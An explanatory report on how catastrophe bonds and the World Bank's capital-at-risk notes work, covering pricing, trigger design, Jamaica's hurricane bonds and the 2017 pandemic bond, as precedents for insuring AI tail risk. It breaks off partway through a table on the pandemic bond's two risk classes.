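# Catastrophe bonds and the World Bank pandemic bond as precedents for transferring AI tail risk

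## What a catastrophe bond is and how its cash flows work

A catastrophe bond is a bond whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a disaster defined in the contract occurs. In exchange, they earn considerably more than a safe bond would pay. Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s to pass hurricane and earthquake risk to pension funds, hedge funds and other investors, and in 2017 the World Bank sold one that covered pandemics. Could investors also insure against disasters that AI systems cause?

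*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, points out that ordinary insurers hesitate to cover extreme AI losses because they have no record of past ones to price them from. A single disaster could also cost more than any one insurer's capital and hit many policyholders at once, whereas insurance works best when claims are mostly independent.

### From Hurricane Andrew to a $66 billion market

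Property insurers faced a version of the capital problem in 1992, when Hurricane Andrew did $27 billion of damage. Insurance covered $15.5 billion of that, according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018), which counts eight insurance companies that failed. The Grantham Research Institute's *What role do catastrophe bonds play in managing the physical risks* (2024) counts 11. Many of the surviving insurers reduced their coverage along the coast, as did many reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Households and businesses still wanted cover, so the industry needed new money, and the capital markets had far more of it than the reinsurers did.

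*Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021) dates the first deals to the mid-1990s, while the Chicago Fed's count starts in 1997. Sales averaged $1.2 billion a year through 2005. Then Hurricane Katrina cost insurers $62 billion, reinsurance prices jumped, and the higher returns attracted new investors. Sponsors sold $4.7 billion of bonds in 2006 and $7.1 billion in 2007.

The market is now many times larger. On 17 November 2026, Evans (2026) reported in *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* that the bonds outstanding had passed $66 billion for the first time, with over $20 billion issued since January. The total was $61.3 billion at the end of 2025, after a record year in which sponsors issued $25.6 billion, according to the *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) from Artemis, a trade publication that keeps a public directory of these deals. Twelve sponsors,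 including Tajikistan and the Kyrgyz Republic, issued their first bond in the first half of 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market records that were broken in H1 2026* (2026).

The growth has brought in new sponsors more than new kinds of risk. The investment firm Euler ILS Partners estimates that US hurricanes make up around 75% of the exposure, according to Artemis. More than 99% of the bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026 covered property against natural catastrophes. An AI bond would therefore have to find buyers among investors whose expertise is mostly in hurricanes.

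### How the money moves

The sponsor of a catastrophe bond is the party that wants protection. It is usually an insurer or reinsurer, though Braun and Kousky also mention Disney, New York's transit authority and the Republic of Chile. The sponsor sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to issue the bond and hold the investors' money, and signs an insurance contract with it.

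Investors pay their principal to the SPV, which invests it in safe assets such as US Treasury bills. The SPV holds these assets as collateral in a trust account, where the sponsor's creditors cannot reach them if the sponsor goes bankrupt. An investor's bankruptcy does not reduce the sponsor's protection, because the investor paid in full on the first day.

The coupon has two parts:

coupon = return on the collateral + risk margin

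The return on the collateral rises and falls with short-term interest rates, so investors in a catastrophe bond take very little interest-rate risk. Almost all of their risk is disaster risk. The sponsor pays them for bearing it through the risk margin, a yearly insurance premium expressed as a percentage of principal.

The average bond runs for three years, and a few run for five. If no covered disaster happens in that time, the SPV sells the collateral at maturity and returns the principal to investors. If one does happen, the SPV sells enough of the collateral to pay the sponsor, and the investors' principal shrinks by the same amount. A contractual test called the trigger determines the payout, and it may use the sponsor's own losses, industry-wide losses or a physical measurement such as wind speed. Some bonds pay all or nothing, while others pay in proportion between an attachment point,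 where investors begin to lose principal, and an exhaustion point, where they have lost all of it. A bond may cover each event separately or add up all the events in a year.

The Chicago Fed reconstructs the history of Mariah Re, which went through nearly all of this in about twelve months. In November 2010, investors put $100 million into the Mariah Re SPV, which placed it in a Treasury money market fund. The sponsor, American Family Mutual Insurance, agreed to pay $6.25 million a year for three years for protection against tornadoes and severe thunderstorms. Once estimated industry losses passed $825 million, the sponsor would receive a dollar for every further dollar of loss, up to $100 million.

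There were 983 tornadoes in April and May 2011. By 31 October the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, which acted as calculation agent (the independent firm that decides whether the trigger conditions have been met), had estimated the covered losses at $836.6 million, which meant investors would lose $11.6 million. On 28 November AIR reclassified one Kansas storm from non-metropolitan to metropolitan. Metropolitan losses carried more weight in the formula, so the change raised the estimate to $954.6 million and added $88.4 million to the investors' loss, which was now the entire $100 million.

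### When the World Bank is the issuer

The World Bank issues what it calls capital-at-risk notes itself, rather than through an SPV. It sells the notes, invests the proceeds and handles the payments to investors and to the country seeking protection, as the World Bank's *Capital at Risk Notes* explains. The country signs a separate insurance or derivative contract with the Bank. The terms of the two contracts match, so the Bank deducts whatever it owes the country after a disaster from what it owes the investors.

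The World Bank's Capital-at-Risk Notes programme began in 2014 with a three-year, $30 million note. The Bank saves the expense of a special purpose insurer by issuing through its own borrowing facilities, according to Artemis' *World Bank hails first cat bond from new Capital-at-Risk Notes Program* (2014). Michael Bennett, who runs this work at the Bank's treasury, told Artemis that being able to issue "off our own balance sheet" had made a major difference. The 2017 pandemic bond was issued under the same programme.

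Because a capital-at-risk note has no SPV, its holders rely for repayment on the triple-A-rated World Bank rather than on the ring-fenced account of Treasury assets that backs an ordinary catastrophe bond. The Bank can use their money while the note is outstanding. Braun and Kousky report that money from Mexico's 2020 bond could go towards sustainable development projects.

The Bank's newest bond for Jamaica gives the arrangement in numbers. In May 2026 the World Bank (2026) priced $200 million of hurricane cover lasting until May 2030, with this coupon:

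coupon = SOFR + 0.12% funding margin + 6.75% risk margin

SOFR is the benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in US dollars. The funding margin is the small amount the Bank adds to SOFR for the use of investors' money, and the risk margin compensates investors for the hurricane risk. Jamaica pays the Bank a premium based on the terms that investors accepted. The bond replaced a $150 million bond whose investors lost all their principal after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. The calculation agent confirmed the full payout nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026).

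### Expected loss, risk margin and multiple

Whether 6.75% is a good price depends on how likely the investors are to lose their money. Extreme disasters are too rare to estimate this from past losses alone, so the sponsor hires a modelling firm, which combines a scientific model of the hazard with data on the property at stake. The firm produces three figures. The attachment probability is the chance that investors lose anything in a given year. The exhaustion probability is the chance that they lose everything. The expected loss is the average share of principal that they lose per year across all modelled outcomes, including the many in which they lose nothing.

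Jamaica's 2026 bond has an attachment probability of 3.86% a year, an exhaustion probability of 1.08% and an expected loss of 2.48%. Dividing the expected loss by the attachment probability shows that, when the bond pays out, it pays about 64% of principal on average. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one payout over four years is close to 15%.

The multiple is the risk margin divided by the expected loss. For Jamaica it is 6.75 / 2.48, or about 2.7, so investors receive about $2.70 in margin for each dollar of expected loss. The difference pays them for tying up money that they may lose all at once, and for the chance that the model behind that estimate is wrong.

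Multiples depend on the supply of capital as well as the risk. Between the end of August 2025 and the end of August 2026, the average risk margin across the market fell from 6.07% to 5.05% even though the expected loss rose from 2.24% to 2.50%, so the multiple fell from 2.7 to about 2 (Artemis, 2026). The rating agency AM Best attributed lower prices at the mid-year renewals to abundant capital (Risk & Insurance, *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market*, 2026). In October, margins, which the trade press calls spreads, fell to their lowest level since 2017 (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*, 2026). They fell again in November, apart from a slight rise in the last week (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*, 2026), which makes late 2026 a cheap time for sponsors to buy protection.

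### A worked example

This example uses a $100 million bond with a three-year term, an expected loss of 2% and a risk margin of 6%, which gives a multiple of 3. The expected loss is typical, since new bonds cluster between 1% and 3% (Evans 2026, *Cat bond market breadth expands*). The collateral is assumed to earn 3.81% a year throughout, the market figure for August 2026. To keep the arithmetic short, the example also assumes that the bond pays all or nothing, that the chance of a disaster is 2% in each year, and that any disaster comes at the end of the year, after the coupon is paid. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

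| Outcome | Chance | Premiums the sponsor pays | Payout to the sponsor | Coupons to investors | Principal returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 94.1% | 18.0 | 0 | 29.4 | 100 |
| Disaster in year 1 | 2.0% | 6.0 | 100 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Disaster in year 2 | 2.0% | 12.0 | 100 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Disaster in year 3 | 1.9% | 18.0 | 100 | 29.4 | 0 |
| Average | | 17.6 | 5.9 | 28.8 | 94.1 |

The sponsor pays $6 million a year, or $18 million in total, and will most probably receive no payout. On average it pays three dollars for every dollar it gets back, which is the same ratio as the multiple. It also pays fees to the modelling firm, the structuring agent and the lawyers, and the Grantham Research Institute notes that these costs lead some critics to doubt whether the bonds are worth the money. A sponsor may still find the price fair, because the alternative is to hold $100 million of its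 own capital in reserve for the same disaster, and shareholders would want a return on that capital too.

If no disaster occurs, investors earn 9.81% a year, with 3.81% coming from the collateral and 6% from the sponsor. Subtracting the expected loss of 2% leaves an average return of 7.81%, four percentage points above the money market. Hardly any investor in a single bond will earn that average, because about 94 times in 100 they will earn more, and otherwise they will lose the whole principal.

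The multiple also gives investors a margin for error. If the true chance of disaster were 6% a year instead of 2%, their average return would drop to 3.81%, and they would earn nothing extra for carrying the risk. Losses from natural catastrophes have so far been well below what modellers expected, with Artemis citing an average realised loss of 0.84% a year across the market. A few decades is a short test for events that should come once in 50 years, and Braun and Kousky warn that a portfolio can grow steadily for a long time before a year like 2017 causes a large loss. AI disasters don't have even a short loss record against which to check a modeller's 2% estimate.

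### What full collateral buys and what it costs

The sponsor's main gain is certainty of payment. An insurer or reinsurer may be unable to pay after a very large disaster, but with a catastrophe bond the money is already in the account. The sponsor also fixes its price for several years, whereas reinsurance contracts usually last one year (World Economic Forum, 2025).

This certainty depends on the quality of the collateral, as investors learned in 2008. Lehman Brothers was a counterparty in the collateral arrangements of some major deals, and the prices of those bonds collapsed when it failed. Nobody issued a new catastrophe bond between September 2008 and January 2009. When issuance resumed, it became standard to hold the collateral in Treasury money market funds.

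Catastrophe bonds can need more capital than traditional reinsurance for the same cover, because separate bonds do not pool their collateral. Suppose a reinsurer sells ten contracts of $100 million each, on unrelated risks that each have a 2% chance of a total loss in any year. It has promised $1 billion, but a reserve of $200 million would pay every claim in more than 999 years out of 1,000, because three or more losses would rarely occur in the same year. Ten separate catastrophe bonds on the same risks would need the full $1 billion, because the collateral of one cannot pay the claims on another. Investors expect to earn a margin on that entire $1 billion.

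If one event can trigger all ten contracts, the reinsurer also needs $1 billion and loses its advantage. The largest natural disasters come close to this case. Braun and Kousky explain that for the rarest and most severe losses, reinsurers gain almost nothing from diversification and must hold a dollar of capital per dollar of exposure. Their shareholders often demand a higher return on that capital than bond investors do, which is why sponsors mostly use catastrophe bonds for the top layer of their risk. An AI failure that hit thousands of firms at once would belong in the same layer, so full collateral would be less of a disadvantage there than it looks.

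It does strictly limit the amount of cover. The whole market is $66 billion, only slightly more than insurers lost to Katrina, and nearly all of it is already committed to natural hazards.

### Why investors want a risk unrelated to the stock market

Investors would ask for much higher margins on catastrophe bonds if hurricanes tended to strike when share prices fell. A pension fund already has most of its money in assets that lose value together in a recession. A bond that loses money only when a storm crosses Florida adds little to the fund's total risk, even if the bond is quite risky on its own, so the fund can accept a lower return than it would want from a corporate bond with the same chance of loss. Catastrophe bond prices hardly moved during the financial crisis, except in the Lehman deals.

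Few pension funds assess storm risk themselves. Specialist funds do it for them, and these funds bought 69% of Jamaica's 2026 bond. They hold many bonds covering different perils and places, which gives their clients some of the diversification that a single bond lacks.

Even for natural hazards, catastrophe bond losses are not fully independent of financial markets. The Chicago Fed notes that a severe earthquake under San Francisco could cause losses on many catastrophe bonds and a large fall in share prices on the same day. With AI, the two would normally coincide. AI Frontiers acknowledges that an AI disaster bad enough to trigger a payout would probably also bring a sharp fall in AI shares, and suggests that buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. That protection costs money, so a buyer who needs it will want a higher margin from the sponsor than on a hurricane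 bond with the same expected loss.

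## How a trigger decides whether investors lose their money

The parties to a catastrophe bond must agree in advance what to measure. They can use the sponsor's own losses (an indemnity trigger), the losses of the whole insurance industry (an industry loss trigger), the losses a computer model estimates (a modelled loss trigger) or a physical feature of the event, such as wind speed (a parametric trigger). Figures that closely track the sponsor's real losses tend to take a long time to collect, while faster figures leave more basis risk, the risk that the payout does not match the loss.

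### Four kinds of trigger

The payment times below come from the OECD's *Fostering Catastrophe Bond Markets in Asia and the Pacific* and Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan's *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (2025).

| Trigger | Data | Who produces the figure | Usual time to payment | Who bears the basis risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own claims | The sponsor, subject to outside verification | Two to three years | Nobody, though investors face moral hazard |
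| Industry loss | Insured losses across the industry | An independent loss-estimating firm | About three months | The sponsor |
| Modelled loss | Physical measurements and a database of property | A modelling firm | About three months | The sponsor, including errors in the model |
| Parametric | Physical measurements only | A public agency measures, and a calculation agent applies the formula | Days or weeks | The sponsor |

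An indemnity trigger works much like ordinary reinsurance. The sponsor settles its customers' claims, adds them up and recovers the amount above the attachment point. This takes time because adjusters must first establish the losses, and some losses are disputed. The reinsurer Gen Re notes in *Cat Bonds* that the parties must also agree on what counts as one event and how long the sponsor may keep adding losses to it.

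Investors in an indemnity bond also worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care against a loss that someone else will bear. From outside, they cannot easily tell whether the sponsor has begun to insure riskier houses or settle claims too generously. The OECD cites a 2020 study by Götze and Gürtler, which found that sponsors of indemnity bonds took less care before a disaster but found no sign that they did so afterwards. Sponsors had a stronger incentive to contain losses when they kept a share of each loss.

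An industry loss trigger uses an estimate of the whole industry's insured losses, which the sponsor cannot inflate by itself. Property Claims Services produces the estimate in the United States, and PERILS produces it in Europe. The law firm Walkers, in *Constructs in industry loss cat bonds* (2024), argues that using a neutral estimate can also speed up payment. The sponsor bears the risk that its own customers suffer more than the industry average. The estimate can also keep changing for months, as it did with Mariah Re, the tornado bond whose investors lost most of their money because of a late revision.

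For a modelled loss trigger, the modelling firm enters measurements of the real storm or earthquake into its model to estimate the loss. Sponsors seldom choose this type, and none of the bonds issued in 2020 used it. Some bonds combine trigger types, such as an industry index for wind and a physical measurement for earthquakes, but investors may find these hard to understand.

Despite the long wait for payment, about 75% of the money raised in 2023 went into bonds with indemnity triggers. An insurer can draw on its reserves while its claims are processed, and it wants a bond that fits the rest of its reinsurance. A government that must clear roads and feed people needs cash within weeks, so poorer countries tend to prefer parametric triggers. A parametric payout also stays the same if the sponsor limits the damage, so the sponsor keeps the full benefit of its precautions.

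### How Jamaica's bond measures a hurricane

Jamaica has bought three parametric bonds through the World Bank. The second, which the World Bank (2024) priced in April 2024, provided $150 million of cover for four hurricane seasons at a risk margin of 7%. In its first eighteen months, the bond paid nothing for one severe hurricane and the full $150 million for another.

The contract divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes. Each box has a threshold for the air pressure at a storm's centre, measured in millibars (mb). Lower pressure generally means stronger winds. The bond pays out only if the storm's track crosses a box while its central pressure is at or below that box's threshold. Artemis reported that the payout then rises linearly from 30% to 100% of principal, depending on the box and the pressure. The smallest possible payout on this bond was therefore $45 million. Payouts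 from several boxes can add up, and a storm below 900 mb in any box costs investors all their principal.

In a hypothetical box with a threshold of 950 mb and full payout at 900 mb, a storm that crosses at 951 mb triggers no payout. The payout is 30% at 950 mb, 65% at 925 mb and 100% at 900 mb. It jumps from nothing to 30% at the threshold, then grows smoothly with the strength of the storm.

Hurricane Beryl tested the trigger of Jamaica's catastrophe bond in early July 2024, two months after investors had paid in their money. The storm's centre passed just off the south coast, and Fortune (2024) reported that officials declared the whole island a disaster area. According to Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, the storm's pressure was 959 mb at its closest, then 961 mb and 965 mb as it weakened. Beryl crossed two of the bond's boxes, where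 Artemis' market sources said the pressure had to fall to 950 mb and 940 mb for a payout. The next box to the north had a threshold of 960 mb. If Beryl had entered that box at 959 mb, Jamaica would have received at least $45 million.

Accounts differ on how close the storm came to triggering a payout. In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), the catastrophe modeller Robert Muir-Wood wrote that the pressure was one or two millibars too high for a payout in one or two boxes. By Artemis' thresholds, it was at least nine millibars too high in the boxes the storm crossed, and the near miss was in the storm's location rather than its pressure. Artemis stressed that its analysis was early and unofficial. Plenum Investments, which held some of the bond, also concluded from the US National Hurricane Center's data that no box had triggered a payout.

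Jamaica's regional insurance pool, the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), did pay for Beryl. *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions* (Ahmed and Rambarran, 2024) reports that the pool owed about $26.6 million under separate policies for wind and rain. The paper objects that the bond's rigid conditions protected investors and left Jamaica exposed, while the country paid $10.5 million a year for the cover. Michael Bennett of the World Bank's treasury replied to such criticism in Fortune: "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print." Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection argued that Jamaica's other arrangements had provided enough money for Beryl, as Artemis reported in *Jamaica's disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*.

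Meenan's argument is a fair defence of the whole programme, because Jamaica had bought the bond for its rarest and worst storms and had other money for the rest. It is a weaker defence of the trigger, because the same storm on a slightly different track could have led to a $45 million payout, regardless of how much money Jamaica had in its other funds.

Hurricane Melissa clearly met the conditions for a full payout. Its central pressure was 892 mb when it reached the boxes on 28 October 2025, according to Artemis' *Hurricane Melissa crosses Jamaica cat bond parametric boxes at 892mb*. That was eight millibars below the level at which any box pays in full. On 7 November the World Bank (2025) announced that AIR Worldwide, the calculation agent, had determined from the storm's pressure and path that a full payout was due. Jamaica received the $150 million on 1 December, 34 days after landfall,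 according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025). CCRIF had confirmed its first payout, of $70.8 million, within days of the storm and later added $21.1 million for rainfall.

Several features of the contract help explain the speed. Jamaica starts the process by sending a notice to the calculation agent and doesn't need to provide evidence of damage. Under the terms of the 2021 bond (World Bank, *Floating Rate Catastrophe-Linked Capital at Risk Notes due December 29, 2023*, 2021), the agent uses the reported storm data and has no duty to check their accuracy. Its finding is final unless somebody gives written notice of an obvious error within three business days. Artemis reports that the 2024 bond used the forecasters' working record of the storm, which is available almost immediately. Some older bonds waited weeks for a reanalysed record that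 was more accurate and sometimes changed the result.

### What moving the threshold does

Basis risk is the risk of either a false negative, where a harmful event triggers no payout, as with Beryl, or a false positive, where the bond pays out for an event that did little harm. Raising the pressure threshold lets weaker storms trigger the bond, so it reduces false negatives and increases false positives.

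To see the size of the effect in an invented example, suppose a storm crosses a particular box in 15% of years and does serious damage in 5.5% of years. Some weak storms do serious damage because they bring heavy rain, and some strong ones do little because they pass over empty land. The bond pays out in full or not at all, and its risk margin is three times its expected loss. The table gives the yearly chance of each outcome under four thresholds.

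| Threshold | Any payout | Serious damage, payout | Serious damage, no payout (false negative) | Little damage, payout (false positive) | Yearly premium per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 mb | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0% | $3 million |
| 940 mb | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 0.3% | $9 million |
| 960 mb | 7.0% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | $21 million |
| 980 mb | 15.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 9.5% | $45 million |

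With a trigger at 920 mb, the bond is cheap but fails to pay out for more than four in five damaging storms. Raising the threshold to 980 mb covers them all, but at a price that no government would pay. Going from 960 mb to 980 mb cuts false negatives by one percentage point and raises false positives by seven. The sponsor pays for those extra payouts through a higher premium.

George Richardson, also of the World Bank's treasury, made this argument after Beryl, as the Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) recounts. Looser thresholds would make the bonds pay more often, and investors would like them less. Jamaica's own three bonds offer a partial test:

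| Year of issue | Cover | Chance of any payout per year | Expected loss per year | Risk margin | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $185 million | 2.37% | 1.52% | 4.40% | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $150 million | 2.34% | 1.50% | 7.00% | 4.7 |
| 2026 | $200 million | 3.86% | 2.48% | 6.75% | 2.7 |

After both hurricanes, Jamaica bought a bond with a 65% higher modelled chance of paying than its 2024 bond, and investors accepted a slightly lower margin for it. This does not refute Richardson, because margins were falling across the market and Jamaica would probably have paid even less for a bond as strict as the 2024 one. Moody's RMS also replaced AIR as the modelling firm in 2026, so some of the increase in the modelled chance may come from a different model of Jamaica's hurricanes rather than from easier thresholds.

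Moving a threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a measurement that tracks the damage more closely, such as rainfall in addition to pressure, or a finer grid. In *World Bank cat bonds*, market sources told Insurance Insider ILS that refining parametric triggers further could help but might raise the cost. Finer detail also has a drawback because, as Ahmed and Rambarran point out, a storm can do heavy damage across a wide area without meeting the exact conditions in any one of the 19 boxes.

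### When several conditions must all hold

Jamaica's bond pays out only if a storm is strong enough while it is in the right place. Beryl entered two boxes at too high a pressure, and its pressure was low enough for a third box that it never entered. Triggers for slower disasters often combine more conditions. The World Bank's pandemic bond, for instance, had conditions on deaths, geographic spread and growth.

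If a bond pays only when conditions 1 to n all hold, and their separate probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

chance of payout ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

A payout requires all the conditions to hold, including the least likely one, so it cannot be more likely than that condition. Adding a condition can therefore lower the chance of a payout or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

How far the chance of a payout falls depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. A bond might require three conditions with yearly probabilities of 10%, 10% and 5%. If the two likelier conditions always hold whenever the rarest one does, the bond pays out in 5% of years. If the three are independent, the probabilities multiply and it pays out in 0.05% of years, or once in 2,000 years. The modelling firm has to estimate where the true probability lies between these figures. It has a long record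 of storms for hurricanes but little evidence for a new kind of disaster, where estimates of expected loss based on the same three probabilities could differ by a factor of 100.

Joint conditions also create false negatives, where a bond fails to pay after an event that everyone recognises as a disaster. Suppose a bond pays only if five tests all register a catastrophe, and each test has a 90% chance of registering one that has happened. If the tests fail independently, the sponsor's chance of being paid is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That chance rises to 90% if the failures all coincide and falls to 50% if no two tests ever fail together.

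A bond could instead pay when any one of several conditions holds. The chance of a payout is then at least as high as the chance of the most likely condition, so the sponsor has fewer false negatives but pays for more false positives.

Joint conditions delay payment as well. If t₁ to tₙ are the dates on which the official data first meet each condition, then:

payment date = the latest of t₁, t₂, …, tₙ + calculation lag + payment lag

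Melissa met every condition within hours of reaching the boxes. The calculation agent then took nine days and the transfer another 25, so the money arrived after 34 days. A slower disaster could have the same two lags under a contract that also imposes a 90-day waiting period. If it passed a test of deaths on day 30 and a test of geographic spread on day 45, the money would arrive on day 124, because the calculation could not start until the waiting period ended on day 90. A quicker calculation agent could shorten the delay by at most nine days, and faster reporting of deaths would not shorten it at all.

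The formula assumes that a condition, once met, stays met. This is true of a running total of deaths, but a growth rate can be high in the first weeks and negative later. If the contract requires all conditions to hold on the same day, growth may fall below its threshold before the other conditions are met. The bond then never pays out, even though every condition was met at some point.

### Five qualities of a good trigger

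Madhav and colleagues list five qualities a trigger needs before the parties to a deal will accept it. It should be simple enough for both sides to have an intuitive sense of when it will pay, and transparent, so that everyone has access to the same data and calculations. It should be objective, which they define as resting on factors that people can measure reliably and consistently, and an independent party should be able to verify it. The parties should also have agreed on all of this in advance.

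A practical reason to keep triggers simple is that when a bond with a complicated trigger pays late or not at all, the sponsor may suspect that somebody made the trigger complicated to avoid paying.

Jamaica's bond does well on these five qualities. Within a day of Beryl's passing, Artemis and Plenum had separately worked out, using only public data, that investors' money was safe. Yet critics cite Beryl as the bond's failure. The five qualities let the parties agree on whether a trigger has been met, but they do not ensure that it is met when people suffer harm. Madhav and colleagues treat that as a separate requirement and put it first in their advice on choosing what to measure. They say the quantity must correlate with the loss that the sponsor wants to cover. Designers usually check this against historical data, which also shows what level is normal.

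A sponsor can discover much of the basis risk before signing. In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, the actuary Xuan You recommends running the trigger through a range of plausible events and showing the buyer where the payout would differ from the economic loss. This may soon matter to more buyers, because in January 2026 Bermuda's financial regulator proposed a new class of special purpose insurer that could sell parametric cover directly to large companies and governments. At present, these buyers have to go through a reinsurer, a risk pool or a development bank.

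### Where an event begins and ends

A trigger also needs an event definition, which states what events the contract covers, what it excludes, and when several losses count as one event. Madhav and colleagues give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two aircraft hit the World Trade Center, and insurers and policyholders went to court over whether this was one event or two, with very large sums at stake.

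Whether the sponsor does better with one event or two depends on the terms. If a policy pays up to $100 million per event and each tower causes a $100 million loss, the sponsor would argue for two events, because the policy would then pay $200 million instead of $100 million. But if a catastrophe bond pays only for losses above $150 million from a single event, the sponsor would argue for one, because the combined loss exceeds that attachment point by $50 million and neither loss reaches it alone. Epidemics raise the same difficulty when a virus mutates, because the new variant may count as part of the old outbreak or as a new event. A fault in one AI model that harmed thousands of firms over several months might also be counted as one event or many.

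Exclusions narrow the definition further. Insurers commonly exclude war and terrorism, and epidemic contracts may exclude outbreaks already under way, deliberate use of a pathogen, and accidental release of an engineered one. Some exclude pandemic influenza because it could cause losses everywhere at once. An exclusion based on cause can delay an otherwise quick trigger, because someone must establish the cause before the bond pays. Jamaica's bond avoids this problem because it covers named storms, which forecasters name before they arrive.

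### Official declarations and manipulation

Letting an authority decide might be the simplest way to avoid disputes over thresholds. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has a $500 million fund that it can draw on when the World Health Organization declares an international public health emergency. Officials can weigh scattered early evidence that a formula would miss, and they can respond to events that nobody foresaw when the contract was written. Ahmed and Rambarran want the World Bank to combine this "soft" trigger with "hard" numerical ones, as it already does in an emergency credit line for disaster-hit countries.

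Madhav and colleagues are wary of using emergency declarations as triggers. Expert judgement, politics and economic worries all influence these declarations, so a modelling firm can hardly estimate how often they will occur, and investors may charge more for the uncertainty. Tying a payout to a declaration may also make officials more or less willing to declare an emergency. This problem is worst when the body that makes the declaration also receives the payout.

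After Hurricane Beryl, a trigger based on a declared disaster area would have paid Jamaica and satisfied the bond's critics, but it would also have given the government a $150 million incentive to make the declaration. The comparison with a credit line does not remove this objection, because a country that draws on emergency credit too readily still has to repay it, whereas bond investors would never get their money back.

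Numerical triggers are also open to manipulation if an interested party produces the numbers. The National Hurricane Center had nothing to gain from reporting a lower pressure for Melissa, and Jamaica had no way to strengthen the storm. With a man-made risk such as a cyberattack or an AI failure, the sponsor may be able to influence both the event and the evidence of it. Disease falls between these cases, because governments cannot start an epidemic at will but do report their own case counts, and may have reasons to report too many or too few. Even an honest count may be too low, because many poor countries lack the laboratories to confirm cases and deaths. An outbreak can therefore spread widely there before the official figures reach a threshold.

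## How the World Bank pandemic bond was built

Ebola spread across Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia in early 2014, and the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. Donors paid for a large response, but much of the money came late. The World Bank's contribution grew from $200 million in August 2014 to more than $1.6 billion by the following April, according to Stein and Sridhar's *Health as a “global public good”* (2017). Michael Bennett of the Bank's treasury estimated in Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017) that a facility set up in advance could have released about $100 million as early as July 2014, three months before money began to flow on that scale.

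Jim Yong Kim, the physician who then led the Bank, told his staff to find a way to have money ready before the next outbreak. He wrote to the reporters for Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) that governments and aid agencies had not reliably provided it. Stein and Sridhar note that people still dispute whether a lack of money was the main reason the Ebola response was slow. Instead of setting money aside for the next epidemic, a donor could pay for trained health workers, laboratories and disease surveillance.

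The World Bank announced the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in May 2016, with a first commitment of $50 million from Japan, as Carrier Management (2016) reported. The reinsurers Swiss Re and Munich Re helped design its insurance, and AIR Worldwide modelled the risk and served as calculation agent. On 28 June 2017 the Bank priced $320 million of pandemic bonds, the first to transfer poor countries' pandemic risk to investors. It issued them directly as capital-at-risk notes rather than through an SPV.

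The PEF's stated aim, quoted in *The devil's in the detail*, was to stop a large outbreak "from reaching pandemic proportions". That required the money to arrive while an outbreak was still fairly small.

### The insurance window and the cash window

The PEF had two pots of money, which the Bank called windows. The insurance window could pay up to $425 million from investors and reinsurers, but only if an outbreak met a list of numerical conditions. The cash window held donors' money, starting with €50 million from Germany, and a steering body could decide to release it.

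The cash window covered outbreaks that the insurance did not, such as a severe epidemic in a single country or a previously unknown disease, which reduced basis risk. Australia was one of the donors, and DFAT's *World Bank Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* described the cash window as the part that would fill the gap between the start of an outbreak and the arrival of large-scale aid. Early money was therefore meant to come largely from the cash window, although it was much smaller than the insurance window. The public launch put less emphasis on this division. Kim told an audience in 2017 that when Ebola next appeared, "a bunch of cash" would go out with the first case.

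The Jamaica Observer (2016) reported that the PEF would cover all 77 countries that could borrow from the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. These countries paid no premium, and any payout was a grant. The PEF could send the money to governments or directly to approved responders such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF. Countries could not use it to prepare for an outbreak, and an outbreak in a neighbouring country did not entitle them to a payout.

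Donor governments paid the premiums. Germany, Japan and Australia gave the facility about $205 million, according to Insurance Journal, and premiums for the insurance window came to $107.2 million, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). These three governments were also the voting members of the steering body. WHO and the World Bank had seats without votes, and Haiti and Liberia represented the countries that might need the money.

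This split the sponsor's usual role between the party that paid for the protection and the party that would receive it. The Bank hoped the prospect of a payout would encourage poor countries to improve disease surveillance, since unreported cases cannot count towards a trigger. Stein and Sridhar worried about the opposite incentive, because a government just short of a threshold might gain millions of dollars from a few more cases.

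### Two classes of risk

The Bank divided the insurance into two classes that investors could choose between. It obtained part of the coverage in each class by selling bonds and the rest through swaps with insurance companies. In a swap, the insurer receives a premium and promises to pay if the trigger conditions are met, but does not buy a bond. The table combines the World Bank's (2017) published terms with the modelled figures in Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

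| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | Pandemic influenza, coronaviruses | Filoviruses (Ebola, Marburg), coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever |
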